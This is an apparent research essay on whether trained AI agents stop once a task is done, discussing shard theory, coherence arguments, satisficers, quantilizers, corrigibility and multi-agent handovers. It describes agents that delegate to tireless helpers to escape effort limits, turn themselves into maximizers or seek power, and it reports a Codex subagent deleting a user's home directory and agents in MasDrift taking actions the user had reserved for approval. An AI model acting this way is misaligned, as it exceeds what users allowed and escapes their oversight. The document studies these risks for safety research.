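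Soares expected the hard tasks to create drives for things like understanding the world and using memory efficiently. He also expected the diamond drive to split into drives for glittering things, or for being near diamonds. He thought the greatest danger would come when the AI reflected on its drives and resolved the conflicts between them, because small differences in how it did so could decide which drives survived. For example, a person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what survives reflection.

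Turner agreed that other drives would form, but asked why they would replace the diamond drive instead of existing alongside it. He argued that an AI that makes most of its decisions according to how many diamonds result would not adopt a new goal that produces none. He added that he had never tried to build a pure diamond maximizer, because he thinks a mind that relentlessly pursues one quantity is "anti-natural", a MIRI term that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to restraint.

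One commenter suspected that reflection would favour the drives most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or the pursuit of power. He compared the rest to his own urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it, which he plans around and doesn't regard as one of his values. An AI could likewise plan around a learned habit of stopping if it came to see the habit as a quirk of its training. The habit would be more secure if the AI also used it in planning, for example by asking at the start of each job what would count as done.

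Turner's story also contains evidence that it may be hard to train an AI to stop. In a part about keeping the AI from settling for too few diamonds, he expects training to reinforce the more aggressive diamond-seeking influences more often, because they reach more diamonds. The trainers then offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50 per cent chance of five. They reward the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average, and penalize the safe choice.

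That pressure would be much weaker in training for a bounded task. If a broom earns one point for each full cauldron and nothing for extra water, a second bucket raises its average reward only from 0.99 to 0.999. Training would slightly favour the second bucket, but a waste penalty of 0.01 points per extra bucket, of the kind Drexler relies on, would reverse that.

### A network that looks for cheese

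Turner and Pope rely mostly on human examples, but Turner also helped test the idea on a small neural network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese had always been in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze.

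The researchers identified 11 channels, or sets of numbers inside the network, that seemed to track where the cheese was. They raised a single number in a channel, at the position matching some other square, to see whether the mouse would go there. They scored the result by how strongly the network's move probabilities favored the path to that square, with 1 as the maximum. On 13-by-13 mazes, changing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that the researchers hadn't found.

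These results fit shard theory fairly well. The network had more than one goal, its choice between them depended on the context, and its pursuit of cheese consisted of many partly redundant pieces. But the network was tiny by current standards and couldn't reflect on its goals. The game also ended when the mouse reached the cheese, so the experiment couldn't show what the mouse would do afterward.

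### Whether language models become more unified

A 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP with Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless, coherent optimizer or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". Researchers have since asked language models to make very large numbers of choices, which gives some evidence about how unified the models' preferences are.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and checked whether a single utility function could account for each model's answers. The fit was better for larger models. No utility function can represent a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the chance of a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. This is good evidence that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow.

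Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, pointed out that earlier checks had changed the question's wording or language, or put unrelated text before it, but had never changed the task the model was doing. They asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The experiment covered more than 1.2 million choices.

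In one part, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture. For each model, the researchers tested 60 combinations of a trait and a pair of jobs. The job made a statistically significant difference in 15 of the 60 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable. In another part, the models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different regions. The order of their preferences stayed broadly the same across jobs, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

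The two studies are compatible. A model might always rank three outcomes A, B, C when writing news and B, A, C when writing a video script. Its preferences would have no cycles in either job, but no single ranking would cover both. Larger models could therefore become more consistent within each context while their rankings differ more between contexts. But five models from several companies are too few to establish that trend, and *Utility Engineering* has the better evidence about the effect of size.

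Different answers can also come from a single motive. A ghostwriter with one fixed ambition would make different choices for a newspaper and for a teenager's video, because the jobs have different requirements. A language model might likewise have the single goal of doing well at whatever job it has.

Another comparison gives the unification thesis little support. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) looks at whether larger models answer more consistently across languages. It reports no systematic relationship between size and how far the models endorsed limits on rights, either among Qwen 3 models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters or in two other families. The comparison covers only one topic, so it doesn't refute the broader trend in *Utility Engineering*.

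Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a different kind of disunity. They gave models each question at least 30 times and split the errors into a consistent part, from repeating the same wrong answer, and a random part, from answers that varied between attempts. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share became. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

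Turner and Pope's shard agent should behave much the same way whenever the same context returns, and differently when the context changes, so this sort of randomness doesn't fit their description. The random errors do count against the idea that a model pursues one wrong goal with perfect consistency. But an agent that fails to stop only on some attempts can still do damage on those attempts.

None of these studies measured what a model does after it has finished a job, and none covered the strongest models of late 2026. A closer test of shard theory would give an agent the same finished piece of work in several settings, such as a school project, a company's code and a hospital's records, with the tools and time to keep working. If its habit of stopping is context-bound, it should stop reliably in settings like those where training rewarded stopping and less reliably elsewhere. If it has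 a general understanding of when work is done, the setting should matter much less.

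## Whether unbounded goals are the simpler thing for training to find

A learned habit of stopping depends on what training happened to reward. Yudkowsky thinks training also tends to produce unbounded goals when nobody is aiming for them. In his 2024 essay on superintelligences and sunlight, he argues that a utility function over an AI's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with "an additional computational gear" that limits it in space, time and effort. If he is right, training that rewards both equally will usually produce the unbounded one.

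The cauldron example makes it look plausible that unbounded goals are simpler for training to find. "Full cauldrons are good" is a short goal. Turning it into a bounded task means specifying which cauldron to fill, by when and with how much effort, and a network has to store and apply each of these details.

"Simpler" could mean that a goal has a shorter description, that gradient descent reaches it sooner, or that more of the networks that fit the training data have it. A goal can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. For example, the combination of a safe is short to describe, but nobody can find it by making small improvements to a wrong one.

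### Pawns, points and careless wins

Yudkowsky uses the example of the chess program Stockfish 16, which gives up a pawn only to set a trap. He says no equally simple version wins just as reliably but lets its opponent have a pawn or two once the win is certain. Such a program could exist, but someone would have to add that behavior.

Readers of the essay pointed to programs that had learned other board games and played carelessly when ahead. In Go, players surround territory with stones, and the higher score wins. Michael Redmond, a Go player who has commented on games AlphaGo played against itself, often saw the winning side give up points near the end. AlphaGo might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left and then win by half a point, the smallest possible margin. These moves never changed who won, and they didn't seem to make the win any safer.

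An invented endgame shows why a program might play like this:

| Move | Chance of winning | Expected final lead |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.9990 | 0.5 points |
| Tidy | 0.9990 | 2.5 points |
| Ambitious | 0.9800 | 12 points |
| Extra safe | 0.9995 | 0.5 points |

A program that maximizes its lead plays the ambitious move. One reader had heard that Go programs trained this way play quite aggressively. A program that maximizes its chance of winning rates the careless move and the tidy one equally, but it chooses the extra-safe move over both, even though that move raises its chance of winning by only 0.0005.

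AlphaGo therefore counts against the idea that a strong player will try to take as much of the board as possible by default. Whether it does depends on the objective, and "win" is no more complicated than "win by as much as possible". But AlphaGo still tried to raise its chance of winning when that chance was already good. It resembles the broom that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, which gains nothing from extra water but can always raise its expected score by making it more certain that the cauldron is full.

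HexHex plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Its developers trained it to maximize its estimated chance of winning. When it is certain to win, it often takes a long route, and some human opponents think it is being mean. The developers tried penalizing long routes. Depending on its size, the penalty either had no effect or made HexHex play worse, though they suspected they hadn't found the right balance.

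This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view, because somebody had to add the eagerness to finish, and adding it proved difficult. But it also offers little reassurance to people who hope that AI systems will stop. HexHex made extra moves that gained it nothing, because nothing in its objective favoured an early end. An AI agent that is indifferent to further work might likewise keep taking needless actions on a user's computer after finishing the job.

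The Go program KataGo came closest to stopping on its own. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Researchers looking for weaknesses in KataGo trained an opponent that holds a small area and leaves KataGo a large one, which KataGo would control if both sides played on. KataGo estimates that its chance of winning is about the same whether it moves or passes, so it passes. The opponent passes too, and wins through a quirk of the scoring rules.

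KataGo lost because it stopped when more work seemed pointless. Anyone who wants KataGo to win has a reason to train that habit away, which supports Yudkowsky's view that pursuing performance makes systems less easygoing. The example also suggests that a trained network might stop only because its estimates are too rough to pick up very small differences. A broom that can't tell a 0.9999 chance of success from a 0.99999 chance has no reason to fetch the next bucket, but it will have one if its estimates improve enough.

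The rules also end all of these games. After checkmate, Stockfish has no moves left to consider.

### What a limit adds to a description

Stockfish's goal covers everything it represents, but that is only a chess game, so the goal is bounded without any extra mechanism to limit it. An AI agent that has learned from a large part of the internet represents much more of the world, so a goal covering all of that could be open-ended. But such a goal needs some way of adding up results across places and dates, which a goal about one set of software tests doesn't need, so it isn't obvious that the wider goal is simpler to specify.

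Suppose the unbounded goal does have the shorter description. A standard way to favour short descriptions is to halve a candidate's starting probability for each extra bit, or yes-or-no choice, in its description. If the limits on space, time and effort add five bits each, the bounded goal starts out 32,768 times less likely than the unbounded one.

Training can overcome that handicap. Suppose trainers reward stopping when the work is done, and a system with the unbounded goal would stop in only half of those situations, by luck. Each example then doubles the odds in favour of the bounded goal. Fifteen examples cancel the handicap, and 25 put the bounded goal ahead by 1,024 to 1. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a preference for short descriptions matters most where training doesn't distinguish between the two goals.

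A third candidate, a system that keeps working except in situations like the examples, would also fit all 25. This is the "surface patch" that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Whether it is the shorter description depends on how varied the examples are, because its list of exceptions grows with each new kind of situation, while "stop when the job is done" stays the same length.

The limit on effort may be especially simple to describe. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described an agent's work as a loop: assess the situation, list the possible actions, predict their results, choose one or give up, act, and compare the result with the prediction. An agent that works extremely hard has a strong bias against giving up. Every version of the loop needs some setting for this bias, and a strong bias is no simpler than a moderate one. The commenter expected that human raters could reinforce giving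 up where they would have preferred it, without much harm to performance elsewhere.

### What gradient descent finds first

In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Ngo said that a mind's rough goal could be obedience just as plausibly as maximizing paperclips. He expected that if developers rewarded obedience across a large amount of data, the drive to obey would become about as strong as the human survival instinct.

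Yudkowsky doubted that rewarding obedience would produce obedience, since natural selection rewarded reproduction and produced people who want other things. He also thought that, even if developers could instil exactly the goal they rewarded, it would be much easier to train an agent to make paperclips than to follow a book of regulations. He argued that an agent with a simple goal will work out complicated behaviour for itself because the world is complicated, whereas an agent that followed the regulations would need a vast number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that".

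Yudkowsky's argument is a good one against limits that come as long lists of rules. But "stop when the job is done" is a short goal, and an agent can work out what it requires in each new case, just as it works out how to get paperclips. If training penalizes overwork in enough different situations, his argument implies that training is more likely to find this goal than a patch with thousands of exceptions.

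Ngo also asked why powerful general optimizers should be more common, among the minds gradient descent might produce, than other agents that score equally well. Yudkowsky replied that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that overlapping patterns are an easy way to solve them all. He said many search procedures will find such patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem.

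The success of general language models since 2021 fits this argument well. The argument explains why training finds general ways of solving problems, but it leaves open what a system does once the problem is solved. A system that can solve many kinds of problems can still stop after one task or continue to others.

They also disagreed about limits in time. Ngo expected agents to lack a long attention span if they trained in settings where one didn't help. He imagined an AI scientist that trains on experiments lasting hours or days and loses track of what it's doing when it runs for a month. Yudkowsky cited Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold one.

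A time limit that exists only because training never ran longer may therefore fail when someone runs the system for longer. It would also be a poor substitute for finishing, since an agent that forgets what it is doing may leave the job half done. AI companies have been working hard to stop agents from forgetting in this way.

Counting the networks that fit the training data is little help in predicting whether an AI will stop when its task is done. Suppose each training episode ends when the job is finished, so that no reward depends on what the AI does next. If ten actions are possible at that point, a naive count assigns a one-in-ten chance to stopping, the same chance to checking the work again, and an eight-in-ten chance to pointless actions. Nobody expects a capable system to behave like that. To conclude that training would produce an AI that always seeks more certainty, one has to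 give simpler networks more weight, and the conclusion then depends on which networks are simpler.

### Limits inside a plan

Some alignment researchers think ordinary planning already contains limited goals. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and plans to build a factory. If the factory uses up all the steel, none is left for paperclips, so the AI has to build a factory that is good enough and leave resources and options for the rest of the plan.

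One way to do this is to check every step against the final goal, but that takes a lot of computation when the planner has many projects. Twenty projects with ten options each give 10²⁰ combinations. Restricting each project to local, reversible changes takes less computation, and such changes are unlikely to damage the other projects. The planner could also set an internal price on whatever the projects share, such as steel or robot-hours, and let each project use more only while the benefit exceeds the price. It would then compare 200 options in each round, ten per project, and adjust the prices until supply and demand match.

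An open-ended goal divides into jobs that stop when time spent on one job delays more valuable work. Suppose a second bucket would raise the chance of a full cauldron by 0.009, while the trip would delay other work worth 0.02 on the same scale. The broom leaves the cauldron and does the other work. The penalty on effort seemed like an extra part when the broom had a single task, but a broom with several tasks already has such a penalty because effort on one delays the others.

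A network might learn restraint as a goal in its own right. A system trained on long projects completes subgoals all the time, so it gets far more practice at doing enough and moving on than at pursuing one thing without end. Developers could then hope that it treats a user's request the same way, as one part of somebody else's plan.

But the restraint normally comes from the larger plan, and an agent with no final goal can't check its steps against one. The prices reflect what the planner wants, so they protect its steel but not the neighbour's garden, unless the planner cares about the garden or about what the neighbour might do. Prices also fall when resources become plentiful. The mathematical result behind this method assumes, among other things, that a resource's value to one project doesn't depend on whether another project has it.

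A researcher who works on corrigibility also objected that an agent with built-in restrictions tends either to find a way around them or to do hardly anything. The researcher preferred an agent that has a rough sense of how reversible its actions should be and asks a person when an action seems unusual.

The argument from subgoals still weakens Yudkowsky's claim about the extra gear. Any competent planner must be able to pursue something only up to a point, whatever its final goal. Training for bounded tasks could reuse that ability, so it would have less to add than the comparison of two utility functions suggests.

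### Whether coherence rules out stopping

An older argument for expecting maximization is based on rationality. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap their apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, leaving them with the same fruit and three fewer pennies. According to coherence arguments, which generalize this example, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes pick a strategy worse by its own standards than another it could have picked. Very capable systems presumably won't do that, so they will be expected-utility maximizers.

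Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this conclusion excludes almost nothing. Any agent perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives it one point each time it does exactly what it would do after the history so far. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. A broom that fetches one bucket and then stands in a cupboard is also a perfect maximizer under such a function, which gives it a point for every minute in the cupboard.

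Shah did expect an agent with an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because an explicitly represented function must be relatively simple. The case for open-ended goals therefore depends on simplicity again.

One commenter replied that reinforcement learning would weed out strange preferences about histories, because training usually grades later outcomes and strategies that run in circles score badly. Circular trades do score badly, because they waste something. But a needless bucket also wastes something, so training that penalizes waste will weed out many needless buckets too.

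Thornley disputed an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, which he posted as EJT, he reviewed the theorems that people cite and found that none shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid such losses. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but the theorem doesn't involve losses. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes two of the axioms.

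One of those two is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley describes a third possibility, called a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first if a dollar is added to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg.

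Suppose the broom has such gaps, and the options are these:

- A: a dry workshop and a 0.99 chance that the cauldron is full
- B: a slightly wet workshop and a 0.9999 chance
- C: a dry workshop and a 0.98 chance

The broom prefers A to C but has a gap between B and each of the others. A trader might persuade it to swap A for B and then B for C, leaving it worse off than when it started. Thornley proposes a policy to prevent this: the broom never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses C and keeps B. This policy never makes the broom act against its preferences, as long as it can foresee the trades and its own later choices, and its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z).

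This broom isn't an expected-utility maximizer, and nobody can exploit it in this way. Because of its gap, it can settle for a 0.99 chance, but it could just as reasonably choose B, so something else has to determine its choice. Thornley's argument also doesn't show that training produces gaps. *Utility Engineering* presents evidence that larger language models have more coherent preferences, but this doesn't settle whether training produces gaps, because a model forced to choose between two outcomes will give an answer whether it is indifferent or has a gap.

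Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a weaker link between coherence and goals. Grace defines "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A broom that fits this definition will keep checking the cauldron. But the force towards goal-directed behaviour can be weak or strong, and training that penalises effort pushes against it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

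### Whether expected-utility theory describes trained systems

In a second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether expected-utility theory explains much about real minds. Ngo wanted to see successful predictions. He said that a theory used to make such strong claims about future AI should also help explain something people can already check.

Yudkowsky answered that it does, since people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. He cited the Apollo programme as evidence, because natural selection trained humans to run around the savanna and they went to the Moon. Ngo replied that people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. Yudkowsky thought there was little else to go on, because natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimization.

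Ngo credited probability theory with applications of the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could credit expected-utility theory with every algorithm that uses expected utility, including optimal stopping, though he thought that would be too easy. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of deciding when to stop, for example when to stop interviewing candidates and hire one. Expected-utility theory therefore covers when to finish a task, and the right time depends on how much utility is lost by continuing.

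The published exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky reproduces part of the public argument that followed. Yudkowsky compared expected utility to calculus, saying that nobody asked Newton to prove calculus was powerful and that the sensible question was whether the planets moved as his equations predicted. Ngo answered that Newton's use of calculus was clearly defined, but he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's idea of goal-pursuing thought was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with a large impact require such thought, but expected AI systems to develop it gradually, as their rules of thumb became less shallow.

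Ngo's demand for predictions was reasonable, and Yudkowsky made one during the second conversation. He said that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to give weights to outcomes and to the paths that might lead to them. It will then roughly multiply those weights to divide limited resources among conflicting plans. A system could do this and still stop if its goal gave enough weight to stopping. Confirming the prediction would therefore vindicate expected-utility theory without showing that unbounded goals are simpler.

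### An experiment that leaves the choice to training

A test of the simplicity claim has to reward bounded and unbounded goals equally. Researchers could train agents on many kinds of hard problem and end each episode automatically as soon as the work passes an outside check. The agents could always choose to do nothing. The reward would depend only on passing, with no penalty for using time or computing, so training would give the agents no signal about what to do after finishing.

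The researchers would then give the agents unfamiliar jobs and leave them running after the work passed. There would be no penalty for using more computing, and further effort could reduce a small remaining doubt about whether the job was done. Yudkowsky would be right if most agents, across many separate training runs, used the time to reduce that doubt, and if training on harder problems made this more common. If most agents did nothing, or acted aimlessly as HexHex does in a won game, training would not generally favour unbounded goals. Repeating the test at intervals during training would show which behaviour appears first.

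Half of the agents should start from a language model trained on human writing, which has many examples of people finishing tasks, and the other half from random weights. If only the first half stopped when their task was done, that would suggest they learned to stop from the writing, and that Yudkowsky is right that training without it finds unbounded goals.

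## Whether a bounded agent stays bounded when it delegates or changes itself

Even if training produces an agent that stops when its job is done, the agent may still be able to rewrite its own code, delegate to another AI system or help train its successor. Any of these could bring back the endless effort that the original agent avoids. An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its way of making decisions when it had the chance to change itself or build a successor.

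Agents with open-ended goals have a built-in reason to preserve them. As Christiano notes on Arbital, an agent that wants X generally wants to go on wanting X. A future self with another goal would produce less of it. It is much less clear that an agent content with *enough* X has any reason to stay that way.

### The lazy person's servant

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has no such reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

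1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility passes its threshold.
2. A maximizer with the same utility function always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So a maximizer can be expected to do the job at least as well, unless other agents punish it for being one.
3. If the satisficer's own work would pass the threshold, then so would a plan to build a maximizer, or to become one.
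4. Nothing in the satisficer's rule forbids that plan.

In Arbital's terms, a satisficer is reflectively consistent, because it approves of its current way of thinking, but not reflectively stable, because it also approves of other ways of thinking.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a very lazy person who finds an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do all the work. The person does this out of laziness, without having become ambitious.

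The cauldron example shows how this could happen. With a penalty of 0.001 for each extra effort, the broom made two efforts and stopped. Suppose it can use its second effort to enchant a helper that carries water and checks for leaks until somebody breaks the spell. The helper makes 1,000 trips and raises the probability of a full cauldron to 0.999999.

| Plan | Probability the cauldron is full | Net value if only the broom's own efforts count | Net value if the helper's trips count too |
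|---|---|---|---|
| One bucket | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two efforts | 0.999 | 0.998 | **0.998** |
| One bucket, then enchant a helper | 0.999999 | **0.998999** | −0.001 |

The penalty made the broom stop because it applied to the broom's own trips. It doesn't apply to the helper's trips, so it now gives the broom a reason to delegate. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 has no such reason, because it would accept any of the three plans.

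Counting the helper's trips as the broom's own solves the problem in this table, but somebody has to decide what qualifies as a helper. Arbital gives the example of a thermostat, which pushes a room towards one temperature for as long as it runs. If devices like that don't qualify, an agent can set up many devices that keep pushing towards a goal without building another agent. If they all qualify, the agent can do hardly any engineering. Arbital suggests that a mild agent could build another agent just as mild, though nobody has a good way to measure mildness.

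### From "permits" to "will choose"

A rule can permit an agent to build a maximizer without making it do so. One commenter on Armstrong's post asked why a satisficer whose prospects were already good enough wouldn't just stay one. Another complained that "satisficer" is an incomplete design because it doesn't specify how the agent chooses among several plans that are good enough. A satisficer faces this choice all the time, whereas a maximizer rarely has to break an exact tie between its best plans. How dangerous a satisficer is depends on how it makes that choice.

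A bounded agent might pick whichever acceptable plan is easiest. Fetching a bucket is much easier than designing a new mind, so a broom that did this would fetch the bucket. Armstrong argued that the reverse is true when the job is complicated and self-modification is simple. An agent asked to cure a disease might find that the easiest acceptable plan is to set a tireless system to work on it. If so, agents are least likely to stay bounded on the hard jobs that people most want capable AI to do.

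A satisficer might instead pick at random among acceptable plans, in which case its chance of picking an unsafe one depends on how many of them are unsafe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the usual argument about power-seeking from maximizers to a much wider class of decision rules. Roughly, an agent with more resources can reach more outcomes, so acquiring resources helps with most of the goals it could be given. If 900 of 1,000 acceptable plans begin by acquiring a powerful helper, a satisficer that is equally likely to pick any of them will acquire one nine times in ten. But a trained network is far more likely to generate some plans than others, so counting every possible plan equally describes it poorly.

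A satisficer sometimes has a positive reason to become a maximizer. In an example from the comments on Armstrong's post, Sally appears on a game show and will settle for an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, so she turns herself into one.

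Sally's threshold is the best result any strategy could give her. With a threshold of 8.5, she would not have needed to change herself. Developers can therefore remove this reason for an agent to change itself by setting the threshold below the best result it could achieve, if they know what that result is.

Armstrong had also tried to design an agent that would keep satisficing, by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the threshold again. He concluded that once such an agent reached the threshold, it would blind itself or switch itself off so that no new evidence could lower its expected utility.

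Even a small chance of a bad choice adds up, because a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer, but a maximizer has little reason to turn back. If each of 3,000 decisions carries an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of creating a maximizer, the chance that at least one will is about 95 per cent. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that a designer who wants the agent to stay bounded has to add something to the rule. Despite his title, it doesn't show that a satisficer wants to become a maximizer.

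### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer adds a standard of normality. It needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action under some ordinary process. The probabilities might be how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantilizer then works like this:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their combined probability in the base distribution is q, a fraction such as 0.1.
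3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The kept actions have a combined probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. An action with base probability P therefore has a probability of at most P/q, and no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes an action that a person would take one time in a million at most one time in 100,000. A maximizer choosing from the same list would take that action every time if it scored best.

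Quantilizing is meant to close the gap in the satisficer's rule. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, explains that maximizing can be a very good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will seldom do it, however well the plan scores. Taylor proved that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

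A quantilizer's bound is only as reliable as its base distribution. Handing a chore to an autonomous AI agent would have been bizarre in 2015, but millions of people now do it. If 5 per cent of the plans in the base distribution give the job to a tireless agent, and all of those plans rank in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose one of them half the time.

Limiting each decision also does not make a long series of decisions safe. An act with a one-in-100,000 chance per decision is almost certain to happen at least once in a million independent decisions. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Applying the rule to whole plans avoids this problem, but it requires a base distribution for whole plans, and a series of ordinary steps can add up to a very unusual plan.

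The bound also limits how often a quantilizer finds good ideas. If people would find a cure one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer finds it at most one time in 100,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model supplying its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. Lowering q increases both its power and its danger.

A quantilizer puts a rough ceiling on effort, which the satisficer's threshold does not. If the most reliable tenth of people would check the cauldron three times, a 0.1-quantilizer might do the same. It would very rarely check a thousand times, because hardly anybody does.

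### Limits that pass from one agent to the next

Christiano's Arthur, who takes whichever action his overseer Hugh would rate highest, doesn't need a standard of normality. On Arbital, Christiano writes that approval-directed systems "inherit reflective stability (or instability) from their overseers". Hugh can give a low rating to any action that would change how Arthur makes decisions. Arthur would also enchant a helper only if Hugh rated that plan above every other, whereas a satisficer could choose it if it was good enough.

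But Hugh rates Arthur's act of enchanting the helper, and nobody rates what the helper does afterwards unless it consults Hugh too, so Hugh has to consider beforehand whether the helper will stop. Christiano also doesn't want Arthur's design to stay fixed, so Arthur can change his reasoning and even his overseer if Hugh approves. Christiano expects Hugh's values to persist while everything else improves. A limit on effort will survive these changes only if Hugh continues to care about it.

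Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to design goals that lead an agent to pass its corrigibility on to any agents it creates. Hudson starts with almost any goal and rewards the agent for each action as if it could refuse all changes to that goal without losing anything. The agent then gains nothing by hiding a shutdown button, and a small bonus for accepting changes makes it accept them. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible.

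The new goal favours the same ordinary actions as the old one, which Hudson presents as an advantage but which is a drawback for stopping. A maximizing broom given the new goal would still flood the workshop until someone told it to stop, though its helpers would also stop when told. The definition also takes as given which actions create agents without the property, and developers would have to recognize those actions in practice.

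Nayebi's agent, with its strictly ordered preferences, does have a bounded task. Nayebi extended the proof to agents that create further agents, and proved a limit on the probability of a safety violation even when training instills the preferences with small errors. But if an adversary can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever misbehave. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. Nayebi can still give a guarantee for a limited period.

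### How long a limit has to last

An agent may only need to stay bounded for a limited period. Carlsmith argues that the most important AI systems are those of intermediate capability, which can do a great deal of alignment research but can't overpower everyone. These systems need to follow instructions and reject dangerous options in the situations they actually encounter, while people restrict what they can do and check their work. Their motives don't need to remain safe under extreme optimization.

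Carlsmith also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares treat taking power as if it had no downside, in which case even a slight ambition would make it worthwhile. An intermediate system would face obstacles and might fail, so its reluctance to take power could outweigh a small ambition. Developers could also raise a system's capability only while it has no dangerous options, then test the improved version before giving it any. On this view, an agent that might turn itself into a maximizer after a thousand years of reflection could still be suitable for this year's work.

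Carlsmith wants these systems to help make the next generation safe, so designing successors would be a large part of their job. An agent whose limits hold except when it builds other agents would be unreliable for that work.

The kind of motive Carlsmith recommends makes this worse in one respect. He wants restraint to apply to the agent's own actions, as it does for a person who refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead to five lies later, because that person isn't trying to minimize the total amount of lying. Similarly, an agent that declines to overwork has no automatic reason to mind if its successor overworks. Carlsmith anticipates this and lists an instruction not to create disobedient successors among those an AI would need. But the successor's restraint then depends on someone having thought of that instruction, and on the agent applying it to borderline cases such as Arbital's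 thermostat.

Carlsmith's argument still makes the problem much smaller. If each new generation has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing the limit unnoticed, the limit has a 95 per cent chance of surviving one handover but only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. Developers who test every generation need to worry about one handover at a time. They lose that advantage if AI systems begin producing new generations faster than people can test them, or if the tests can't reveal what a more capable system would do with more options.

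### What survives a handover between today's agents

AI agents already hand work to one another many times a day without a person in between. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) describes how limits can weaken as agents pass instructions on. An instruction not to delete anything outside one folder can become "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary. In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

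Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured how often this sort of thing happens. They wrote 600 harmless office tasks in which the user asked for some preparation and reserved the next step for their own approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had a tool for faxing it. This is close to a test of finished-task behaviour, because the temptation was to carry on after the requested work was done. These are the averages for five models:

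| Arrangement | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action | Tasks with all the requested work done |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Network of equals | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

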